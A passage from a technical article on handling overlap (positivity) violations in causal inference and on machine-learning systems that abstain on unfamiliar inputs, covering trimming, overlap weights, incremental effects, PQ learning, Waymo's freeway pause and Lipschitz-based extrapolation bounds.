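The advantage grows when treatment decisions recur, because overlap is then more likely to fail (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021, *Incremental causal effects*). Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 possible treatment histories. Kennedy calculates that even a simple randomised trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing any of them. An incremental analysis summarises the range of policies with a single curve showing the mean outcome at each δ.

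### Four groups of patients

The following invented example applies all three methods to the same data. Four patient groups of equal size differ in how often they receive a drug, and guidelines bar it entirely for group A. Let m be group A's unknown recovery rate with the drug.

| | A | B | C | D | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the drug | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | |
| Recovery rate without it | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
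| Recovery rate with it | m | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | |
| Share of original population | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25m − 0.0625 |
| Share after trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.075 |
| Share with overlap weights | 0 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0.093 |
| Chance of getting the drug if δ = 2 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.0075 |

The first three estimates are average effects of the drug on recovery. The original average effect could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.19, depending on m. Trimming gives a single estimate, 0.075, but removes group B as well as group A. The optimal rule would also remove both, because k is 21 for group B and averages about 5 in groups C and D. Group B benefits most from the drug, so the trimmed estimate is well below 0.117, the average across the three groups with overlap. Overlap weights reduce group B's weight without removing the group, and give an estimate of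 0.093.

The last estimate is much smaller because it compares a modest change in prescribing with current practice. Doubling the odds of treatment would raise the share of patients who get the drug from 33.8% to 41.3% and the overall recovery rate from 47.5% to 48.25%. That is about one extra recovery for every ten extra patients treated.

Raising δ without limit would give the drug to everyone in groups B, C and D. Compared with giving it to nobody, this would raise the overall recovery rate by 0.0875. The average effect of treating all four groups would also be 0.0875 if the drug had no effect in group A. A reader who mistakes the incremental result for the original average effect therefore makes an assumption about m.

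### Continuous treatments

Overlap is harder to achieve when a treatment can take many values, because a claim about one dose requires every kind of patient to have had some chance of receiving it. *Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024) extends Kennedy's method to this case with exponential tilting, which replaces f(a | x), the density of dose a among patients with characteristics x, with a density proportional to e^(δa) f(a | x). A positive δ makes high doses more common, but any dose with zero density stays at zero. *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (2026) does the same for several exposures at once, such as a mixture of pollutants.

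Researchers often want to know what happens at a particular dose, though, and a tilt doesn't answer that. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, stay closer to the original question. They study HIV-positive children in Zambia and Uganda taking the drug efavirenz and ask how the risk of viral failure depends on its concentration in the blood. Children who clear the drug slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations, and those who clear it quickly may rarely reach high ones.

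For each kind of child, Bao and Schomaker find the range of concentrations common enough to count as supported, for example the densest region containing 95% of the distribution. They assign every child the target concentration if it lies in that child's range, and the nearest supported concentration if it doesn't. The resulting feasible dose–response curve gives the expected outcome of aiming for each target. They also report the non-overlap ratio, the proportion of children for whom the target is unsupported.

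In this dataset, support is good between about 1 and 3.5 mg per litre, and the feasible curve there stays close to the standard one. The two diverge mainly outside that range. The point plotted at 6 mg per litre may describe many children at much lower concentrations. Once the target is above every child's range, raising it further changes nobody's assigned concentration, so the curve becomes flat by construction. Readers can use the non-overlap ratio to avoid mistaking this for a biological plateau.

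### Uncertainty after trimming

Analysts usually have to estimate the propensity score, so they don't know exactly whom a cutoff should exclude. A patient with a true score of 0.101 could have an estimated score on either side of 0.1, and a repeat of the study would retain a slightly different population. In their 2006 paper, Crump and colleagues therefore make claims only about the sample they keep. A sharp cutoff on an unknown score makes the efficiency bound for the corresponding wider population infinite.

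*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) accordingly treats such confidence intervals as descriptive. Using LaLonde's data, it estimates that training reduced earnings by $1,284 in the full sample, with a 95% interval from $291 to $2,278. The trimming rules it tries retain only 11–16% of the sample, and it stresses that the trimmed estimates apply to those people and do not answer the original question.

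When the violation is only practical, an analyst may not need to change the population. In *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, Dorn (2025) keeps every patient but caps the largest weights, with a cap that loosens as the sample grows. A model of the outcome corrects most of the resulting bias. Dorn proves that ordinary confidence intervals can then be valid for the full population even when the efficiency bound is infinite, provided the models of the outcome and the propensity score are accurate enough. In simulations with very weak overlap, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.5% of the time with 10,000 cases and 95.3% with 100,000.

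Dorn's method also makes it possible to estimate how much trimming changes the answer. The full-population effect differs from the trimmed one by

(share dropped) × (effect among those dropped − effect among those kept).

In the catheterization data, the 0.1 rule drops 18% of patients. The estimated increase in mortality is 5.8 percentage points among those who remain and 6.1 in the full sample, which implies an increase of 7.4 among those dropped. The gap between 5.8 and 7.4 could easily be noise. With a standard error of 1.8, the full-sample estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 2.6 to 9.6 points, close to the 3 to 10 that Susmann and colleagues obtained from their bounds. Dorn relies on the outcome model where overlap is weak, whereas the bounds are calculated for the worst case there.

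Dorn's method requires every propensity score to be strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't help with a group like A, whose members never get the drug. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) also tries to account for the patients that trimming leaves out, but does so by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with patients' characteristics.

### Has the analyst dropped the original question?

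Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, object that a new estimand is a new scientific question, which may not be worth asking. They prefer to keep the original population and policy and to report bounds. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between staying close to the original question and being able to identify the answer. It also mentions adjusting for fewer characteristics, which can restore overlap but may bring back the confounding that the adjustment was meant to remove.

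How serious the objection is depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between the drug and standard care for patients like those in groups C and D needs the trimmed estimate, and group A is irrelevant to its choice. If a regulator is considering whether to lift the restriction on group A, none of the three methods helps, however precise their estimates are, because all of them give m a weight of zero. An interval from −0.06 to 0.19 at least shows the regulator that the data don't settle the question.

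A related complaint is that readers can't tell whom the new answer applies to. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) gives an example from a study comparing admission to intensive care with admission to an ordinary ward among 1,507 patients with severe sepsis. Applying the 0.1–0.9 rule to four important characteristics produces a population defined by a weighted sum of age, other illnesses, blood lactate and a severity score. A doctor could hardly use this sum to decide whether the findings apply to a particular patient.

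The paper looks for the largest group that simple limits can define without including anyone the original rule would exclude. That group is the 1,208 patients with severity scores between 5 and 29 and lactate between 1.2 and 5.8 mmol per litre. The original rule excluded only 108 patients, so the clearer definition excludes another 191 who had adequate overlap. Many of the most severely ill patients are excluded, since almost all of them went to intensive care. The study found no evidence of a difference in 60-day mortality among those who remained, but this result is of little use for judging the value of intensive care for the sickest.

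Overlap weights define a population that has no boundary to describe. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, recommend publishing a table of the weighted population's characteristics, like the one that describes participants in a trial report. Readers can see from the table what the average person in the population is like, but a doctor can't tell from it how far the result applies to a particular patient.

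Even with such a table, a further difficulty is that the weights depend on current practice, so the target population changes when practice does. Suppose doctors began giving the drug to 95% of group D rather than 80%. Group D's share of the weighted population would fall from 35% to 14%, and the estimated effect would rise from 0.093 to 0.107, although no patient responded any differently. Two hospitals with identical patients could likewise report different effects because their doctors prescribe the drug at different rates.

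Defenders of incremental interventions reply that the original question was often unrealistic. No health service would give a drug to every patient regardless of condition, but doctors might prescribe it slightly more often, and Kennedy suggests that judges might likewise become slightly more lenient. This is a fair point, but nobody can instruct doctors to double each patient's odds of treatment, and a real campaign to increase prescribing would probably affect some groups more than others. Kennedy accepts that the results will often be more descriptive than prescriptive.

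Much of the dispute is about how to present results. Crump and colleagues concede that it would generally be hard to argue that their trimmed population is of intrinsic interest, and they do not try to. They recommend reporting the precise estimate for the subpopulation alongside the imprecise one for everyone. Lu and colleagues similarly advise analysts who use inverse-probability weights to report the overlap-weighted estimate as a secondary result. A large gap between the two estimates can mean poor overlap, effects that differ between patients, or both. This advice works for practical violations of overlap, but when the violation is structural, there is no valid point estimate for everyone, so analysts have to report bounds for the full population alongside the narrower estimate.

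### The narrower claim about a tested model

For the model whose tests cover 90% of the inputs it will receive, the narrower claim is that its failure rate is 0.02 on the covered inputs. Out of 1,000 requests, the developer can expect about 18 failures among the 900 that the tests cover, but has no estimate for the other 100.

The claim is useful only if customers can tell which of their requests it covers. They can check a boundary such as "questions in English about a supplied document", but not one such as "inputs that our testing process had some chance of producing". Even with a clear boundary, people will send requests outside it unless something stops them, which is one reason to build systems that abstain.

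Developers can misuse this freedom to narrow the claim. Suppose a tenth of the covered inputs belong to a category where the model fails 11% of the time, and the model fails on 1% of the rest. The average failure rate is 2%. By quietly leaving that category out of the claim, the developer could halve the reported rate without improving the model. Crump and colleagues choose whom to keep without looking at outcomes, and a developer can take the same precaution by deciding which inputs the claim covers before running the tests.

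## Letting a system decline inputs unlike its training data

Trimming narrows a claim, but the model still answers requests outside it. If the system instead abstains on inputs that it classifies as unlike its training data, the narrower claim can hold for everything it answers. Suppose a filter refuses exactly the 10% of inputs that the tests in the running example did not cover. The model then fails on 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 of all requests, which is the lower end of the worst-case interval [0.018, 0.118]. This rate does not depend on the unknown mean m, but one request in ten gets no answer.

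If a filter mistakenly lets through a share u of the uncovered inputs, the failure rate is at most 0.018 + 0.1u, even if the model fails on all of them. At u = 0.05 this is 0.023. If the filter also refuses 3% of covered inputs by mistake, total refusals rise to 12.2%. Measuring u doesn't require grading the model's answers, but it does require recognising which inputs are uncovered. Recognising them is easy when the boundary is the language of a question, and much harder when it depends on a distance between long prompts.

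### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, asked what an abstaining classifier can guarantee when the inputs in use may be anything at all. Labelled training examples come from a distribution P, and the inputs in use come from another distribution Q. The learner also sees a batch of inputs from Q without their labels. It produces a classifier h, which labels each input 0 or 1, and a set S of inputs on which to use h. Outside S, the system abstains. If f is the true labelling rule, the two quantities of interest are

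rej(P) = the probability that an input from P falls outside S

err(Q) = the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h(x) ≠ f(x).

A PQ learner must keep rej(P) + err(Q) below any chosen ε, with high probability, for every P, every Q and every f in a known class of rules. Because err(Q) is a share of all inputs, including refused ones, a system that refuses 90% of inputs and gets half of the rest wrong has an err(Q) of only 0.05.

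No learner can guarantee few refusals on an arbitrary Q, so the limit on refusals applies to P, even though users experience the refusals on Q. If every training example were the same input, for instance, a learner could avoid errors on other inputs only by refusing most of them.

The unlabelled inputs matter because almost every classifier makes some mistakes, and an adversary who finds a misclassified input can send it thousands of times. Only the sudden cluster of copies is suspicious, and a filter that judges each input separately can't detect it.

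### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, is easiest to follow when each input is a number and the true rule gives label 1 to the numbers in some unknown interval. Suppose the training examples with label 1 run from 3 to 5, and the nearest examples with label 0 are at 1 and 8. Rejectron then works as follows:

1. Fit h to the training examples. Here h might be the interval from 3 to 5.
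2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most unlabelled inputs that the system still accepts.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, stop. Otherwise, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

In this example, c stretches from just above 1 to just below 8, so it disagrees with h between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 8. If ε is 0.01 and 4% of the unlabelled inputs lie in those two regions, Rejectron rejects the inputs in both. Every interval that fits the training data agrees with h on the remaining inputs, so Rejectron stops and makes no errors on the inputs it accepts. If only 0.5% of the unlabelled inputs lie in those regions, Rejectron stops at once, accepts everything and misclassifies at most 0.5% of the inputs.

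Now suppose that every training example has label 0, as when a developer wants to detect illegal images but has none to train on. The true interval must then lie in a gap with no training examples. Rejectron refuses every input in a gap that holds more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, and labels the rest 0. It may therefore refuse an input in a narrow gap that holds many unlabelled inputs but accept one that is alone in a wide gap.

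The limit on errors holds because f agrees with h on the training data, so f is one of the candidates in step 2, and Rejectron can't stop while f and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch. The limit on refusals holds because Rejectron never refuses a training example and the refused region stays simple. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. This keeps the region simple enough that, if it contained much of P, some examples in a large training set would probably have fallen inside it.

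### How many examples the guarantee needs

The number of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can give label 1 to the outer two of three points and 0 to the middle one. When Q equals P, a classifier trained on n examples has an error rate of about d/n. For arbitrary Q, Rejectron's error and refusal rates are each about √(d/n). With d = 10 and n = 100,000, d/n is 0.0001 and √(d/n) is 0.01, a hundred times higher.

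Those figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large here. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rej(P) is at most ε\* and err(Q) at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For the same d and n, with δ = 0.05, ε\* is about 0.099. The theorem therefore allows the system to refuse 10% of inputs from P and get 20% of inputs from Q wrong. Reducing ε\* to 0.01 would take about 14 million labelled examples.

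The square root comes from a trade-off between errors and refusals. A lower ε reduces errors but allows more rounds, and so a more complicated refused region. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, errors are about ε and refusals about d/(nε). If d/n = 0.0001, both are 0.01 at ε = 0.01, but refusals rise to 0.1 at ε = 0.001. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and some P and Q, every learner's expected rej(P) + err(Q) is at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs it sees. Easier problems may allow better rates.

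They also ran small experiments on handwriting, training classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and testing them on two sets of new images. In the first set, half the images were capital letters. In the second, half were images that a classifier had got wrong, repeated thousands of times with invisible changes. SelectiveNet, an existing method that does not use unlabelled test images, had an error rate of 0.8% on the first set and 77% on the second. A simplified version of their approach trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and refused images that this model clearly identified as test images. With a suitable cutoff, it kept errors low on both sets while refusing few ordinary lower-case letters.

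### When use and training barely overlap

A limit on refusals in training implies only a loose limit on refusals in use:

rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If 90% of requests follow P and the other 10% are of kinds that P never produces, TV is 0.1. With rej(P) = 0.01, the system then refuses at most 11% of requests. If P and Q have disjoint supports, TV is 1 and the limit is vacuous, so a system could refuse every request and still satisfy the definition of PQ learning.

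The guarantee is more useful where P and Q overlap. Refused inputs that are at most five times as common in use as in training make up no more than 5 × rej(P) of all requests, or 5% in this example.

### What the guarantee assumes about the true rule

PQ learning allows any Q, but not every f. Suppose that in the interval example the true rule also gives label 1 to numbers between 20 and 21, where there are no training examples. The true rule is then no longer a single interval, and every interval that fits the training data gives those numbers label 0. Rejectron therefore accepts them, however many arrive, and gets them all wrong. It would also accept an input of one million, because it rejects only inputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, and those rules can agree on inputs very far from the training data.

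The assumption that f belongs to a known class is thus an extrapolation assumption. A richer class makes the assumption more plausible but increases d. For a large neural network, d can easily exceed the number of labelled examples, and then the limit on errors is above 1.

The guarantee also requires f to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this reasonable for detecting illegal images, because US law classifies an image by its content alone, but they note that the law may change.

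If no rule in the class is perfect but at least one has an error rate of at most η on both P and Q, no learner can guarantee that errors on Q and refusals on P are both below √(η/8). This bound is 5% when η = 0.02. The developer must also know η in advance, and can't check its value on Q without labels from Q.

### The cost of refusing

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each refusal a fixed cost α, where an error costs 1. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses refusals to minimise the worst loss that any of these rules could imply. The expected loss per input is at most

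α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and 10% of inputs outside the training distribution's support, this is 0.1α + 0.0036. The second term shrinks like d/n, not √(d/n), because the guarantee covers only refusals in use and doesn't separately bound refusals on P. Kalai and Kanade also warn against the alternative of refusing wherever the remaining rules disagree, because with a flexible class this can mean refusing every input, even when P and Q are identical.

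In the running example, refusing an uncovered input incurs a loss of α, while answering it incurs an average loss of m. Refusal is therefore better if m is above α, but the tests don't measure m. Per uncovered input, answering could lose up to 1 − α more than refusing, and refusing could lose up to α more than answering, so the minimax-regret rule favours refusal whenever α is below ½. If the developer assumes that m is at most 0.12, the threshold falls to 0.06. At α = 0.1, the rule therefore favours answering with this assumption and refusing without it.

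A single α also doesn't show whose inputs are declined most often. The system will tend to decline more often for people whose data are scarce in the training set, and Goldwasser and colleagues worry that developers will use abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data. Their example is commercial systems that infer gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They advise against PQ learning for such systems and recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

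### Faster algorithms

In each round, Rejectron must find the rule with the fewest errors on a specially constructed dataset. For many simple classes of rules this search is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it quickly. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, including halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. These learners assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, but they allow any test distribution Q.

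*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster algorithms for some richer classes, such as DNF formulas. These are lists of alternatives like "fever and cough, or rash and swelling". For a formula with s alternatives over N yes-or-no variables, and training inputs drawn uniformly at random, the running time is N raised to a power of order (log s)², compared with roughly √s in the best earlier result. If s grows from 10,000 to 100 million, the earlier power grows about a hundredfold and the new one only fourfold.

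The filter starts from a rule fitted to the training data. Among inputs to which this rule gives label 1, it looks for a polynomial whose average value is much higher in use than in training. It then refuses the inputs on which the polynomial is largest, does the same for inputs with label 0, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. Each round of refusals removes a much larger share of the inputs seen in use than of the training inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that if the rule has low error in training, it also has low error on the accepted inputs. The proof requires polynomials that stay above and below the true rule, with a small average gap between them on the training distribution.

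Some such assumption about P appears hard to avoid. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied systems that may refuse a whole batch of inputs but not individual ones. They prove that any efficient method for this seemingly easier task yields an efficient PQ learner. Both tasks are therefore hard without assumptions about P, even for halfspaces. The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees Q. Real photographs and prompts don't follow uniform or Gaussian distributions, so developers can't rely on guarantees that assume those distributions.

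### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a self-driving car takes many actions in a row, and one bad action can lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this setting. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in a new one. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and it must do almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops.

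The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of others that also fit them, called validators. It follows the first policy and stops when a validator would act differently. The number of validators needed depends on how often the developer will tolerate stopping too late, not on the length of the task. If policies are deterministic, n demonstrations and n unlabelled sequences limit both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the largest possible cost, to about √(log |Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a 100-step task, the guarantee from applying Rejectron separately at each step would need 10,000 times as many demonstrations.

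If policies choose actions at random, one small difference means little, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a budget. The error then shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes 16 times as many demonstrations.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with an expert taking over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much this arrangement narrowed the performance gap between the unaided learner and the expert, as a share of that gap.

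| Environment | Change from training | Gap closed | Training-environment episodes with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Because the expert finishes each interrupted episode, these figures measure whether the handover came in time and are weak evidence of how much the learner could do alone. In every environment except Pendulum, simpler stopping rules did about as well. SeqRejectron closed none of the gap when the only change was a single shove to the walker at the start, because the later situations looked like those in training.

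Goel and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment, and that after a large change the system may stop in nearly every episode. They also assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which would be a strong assumption for a car at freeway speed.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Operators can also withdraw a system from a whole category of use, as Waymo did with freeways in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway on 5 November. In a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways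 on 11 November. The order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It kept its service on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

A route planner can check before a trip begins whether it uses a freeway, but a car may have to recognise a construction closure when it gets there. The three cars that drove into the closure didn't recognise it in time to stay out. Excluding all freeways avoids relying on cars to recognise freeway closures, but it rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

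The incidents illustrate how little an average can show about a rare situation. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, but that figure combines all their driving. The incidents don't prove that Waymo's training data lacked construction closures, since its cars had driven on freeways for years before they carried passengers there.

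*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, after several cars drove into closed construction sections, and began to restore them in late July. The department said that cars kept entering construction zones despite the fixes. Waymo must show that its cars can handle these zones safely before the department lifts the new restriction. The suspended service no longer produces evidence about them, so Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

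## Bounds that assume the outcome changes gradually

Trimming and abstention give no answer for the uncovered cases, and worst-case bounds ignore what the covered cases suggest about them. Suppose a drug trial enrolled patients up to the age of 75, and 60% of the 75-year-olds recovered. Under worst-case bounds, the recovery rate among otherwise similar 76-year-olds could be anything from 0 to 100%, though few doctors would believe either extreme. If we assume the rate changes by at most 2 percentage points per year of age, it lies between 58% and 62% at 76, and between 50% and 70% at 80.

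A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance between inputs. L is the Lipschitz constant, which here is 0.02 per year.

### Why assume smoothness

An analyst who wants an answer for everyone usually fits a regression model to the covered cases and applies it to the rest. Every such model extrapolates by some rule, which the analyst may not have chosen deliberately. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) points out that tree-based models predict a constant outcome beyond the edge of the data, while neural networks extend their predictions in a straight line. Two models can therefore fit the covered cases equally well and give very different predictions for the others.

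A smoothness assumption limits how fast the outcome can change. The fitted model then has to be accurate only where there are data to check it, and the analyst relies on the limit elsewhere. The population and the question stay the same, and the bounds widen as cases get further from the data. The limit, L, also measures how strong the assumption is. If L = 0, the outcome is the same everywhere, and as L grows the bounds approach the worst-case bounds.

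### Deriving the bounds

Let μ(x) be the mean outcome, under the condition of interest, for cases with characteristics x. The assumption is that, for any two kinds of case x and x′,

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′).

If x′ is covered and x is not, rearranging gives limits on the unknown mean:

μ(x′) − L · dist(x, x′) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(x′) + L · dist(x, x′).

Every covered x′ gives an interval like this, and μ(x) must lie in all of them, so the bounds are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

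Suppose that the risk of a complication is 0.30 at age 70 and 0.34 at age 74, that there are no other data, and that the risk can change by at most L = 0.02 per year. At age 72, the first figure gives [0.26, 0.34] and the second gives [0.30, 0.38], so the risk lies in [0.30, 0.34]. Age 76 is also two years from the nearest data, but the interval there is [0.30, 0.38], twice as wide, because the figure for age 70 is too distant to narrow it. Bounds can therefore be tighter in a gap within the data than at the same distance beyond the edge.

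Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn these limits into bounds on an average. They want to know how well a new decision rule would perform, using records made under an old one that never took some of the actions the new rule would take. As in the two-part decomposition, the data identify the contribution of the covered cases. For the rest, let wᵢ be the probability that the new rule treats case i, and let tᵢ be a candidate value for that case's mean outcome under treatment. The lower bound on the uncovered part comes from choosing the values tᵢ to

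minimise (1/n) Σ wᵢtᵢ over the uncovered cases,

subject to |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · dist(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of cases,

and tᵢ = μ̂(xᵢ) for every covered case,

where μ̂ is the fitted estimate of μ. Maximising instead gives the upper bound. This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear. With about n² constraints, a general-purpose solver could need on the order of n⁵ operations in the worst case, or 10²⁰ for 10,000 cases.

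Khan and colleagues show that no solver is necessary, because constraints between two uncovered cases never matter. Suppose a covered case has a mean outcome of 0.6 and L is 0.1. One uncovered case is 3 units away from it, a second is 4 units away, and the two uncovered cases are 5 units apart. The covered case implies that the first mean is at least 0.3 and the second at least 0.2. Going to the second case by way of the first gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is weaker. A detour can never give a tighter limit, because the triangle inequality makes it at least as long as the direct route. Each uncovered case can therefore take its own lowest value without breaking any constraint, and the lower bound is

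(1/n) Σ wᵢ · maxⱼ [μ̂(xⱼ) − L · dist(xᵢ, xⱼ)],

where the sum runs over uncovered cases i and the maximum over covered cases j. Computing this takes about n² operations, or 100 million for 10,000 cases. If the outcome must lie between 0 and 1, the analyst replaces any limit below 0 with 0 and any limit above 1 with 1, and the formula still holds. With unlimited data, the bounds are sharp: nothing narrower follows from the data and the assumption.

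Estimating the sharp bounds accurately can take a lot of data. With d recorded characteristics, the mean squared error of the estimated bound shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, and Khan and colleagues prove that no estimator can do better in general. The maximum in the formula depends on particular covered cases, so the analyst has to estimate μ accurately at individual points, and only nearby observations help. Halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data with one characteristic, 128 times with five and 1,024 times with eight. For worst-case bounds, it takes 4 times as much regardless of the number of characteristics. Adding characteristics also tends to increase the distances themselves.

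### Tests on yeast and news articles

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,299 records from a standard yeast dataset. Each record has eight characteristics between 0 and 1 and one of four labels. An action is a guess at the label, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The new rule guesses labels with the probabilities given by a logistic regression. The old rule is the same except that it never makes a guess whose probability is below 0.05. The right labels are known, so the new rule's true success rate is known too. The table gives the proportion of intervals that contained this rate, allowing a margin of 0.01, over 10,000 repetitions.

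| L | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| No limit (worst-case bounds) | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 in large samples occurred because the fitted function changed faster than L allowed, even among the covered cases. The linear program then had no solution, which Khan and colleagues counted as a miss. Data can therefore show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough for the uncovered cases.

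The high coverage at L = 4 and L = 5 is weak evidence for the paper's claim that these values are plausible. At L = 5, two records that differ by 0.2 in a single characteristic already place no limit on each other's outcomes, so the intervals may have been valid mainly because the assumption barely narrowed them. The low coverage at n = 1,000, even with no limit on L, reflects sampling error, which these intervals don't account for.

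The other experiment uses visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues took one hour of data and kept only the visits consistent with a more selective rule. Under that rule, users who score 0.5 or less on one characteristic, and so seem unlikely to click, see only articles expected to do well. Khan and colleagues then estimated what the click rate would be if the cutoff were lower. Users who score between the new cutoff and 0.5 would sometimes see articles that the selective rule never showed them.

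| New cutoff | Cases without overlap | Reduction in width from assuming L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The reductions are relative to the worst-case bounds. Assuming L = 1 narrows the bounds so much because the affected users are close to the covered ones. With a cutoff of 0.40, none is more than 0.1 from the edge of the region with overlap. The assumption may sound weak because it doesn't limit how much click rates can differ between users at opposite ends of a characteristic's range. Worst-case bounds are also easy to improve on here, because they allow for all the affected users clicking, when actual click rates are only a few per cent.

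Khan and colleagues used the random data they had set aside to estimate the click rate the new rules would have achieved. Simply applying the fitted model to the uncovered cases overestimated this rate. At larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

### Using the slopes in the data

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the outcome changes but not whether it rises or falls. Pfister and Bühlmann propose using more of the information in the data. They assume that, in every direction, the slope outside the data lies between the lowest and highest slopes inside it.

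Suppose an analyst observes a function f on the inputs from 0 to 1, where f(1) = 3 and the slope ranges from 1 to 2. If the slope stays in that range beyond the data, f rises by between 1 and 2 from x = 1 to x = 2, so f(2) lies between 4 and 5. A Lipschitz assumption with L = 2 gives the wider interval [1, 5] because it also allows f to fall. If the observed slope were 1.5 everywhere, the first assumption would give exactly f(2) = 4.5, so a straight line would continue as a straight line without the analyst having to choose a linear model.

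The calculation is similar in several dimensions. For a target x and an observed point x₀, the analyst starts from f(x₀) and adds the distance to x times the lowest or highest slope in that direction anywhere in the data. Each x₀ gives an interval, and the bounds are again the tightest limits. If the outcome doesn't depend on some characteristic, the slope in that direction is zero, so moving any distance along it adds no width. In simulations, Pfister and Bühlmann ranked inputs by the width of their bounds and found that predictions stayed accurate for about 75% of them, compared with only about 50% when they ranked inputs by distance from the data.

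The assumption also comes in higher-order versions, and the choice of version can change the bounds a great deal. The second-order version limits how fast the slope changes. Suppose the slope in the example rises steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. If it keeps rising at that rate, it reaches 3 at x = 2, and f(2) is 3 + 2 + ½ = 5.5. The first-order version doesn't allow a slope above 2, so its interval of 4 to 5 excludes this answer. Observations between 0 and 1 cannot show which version is right.

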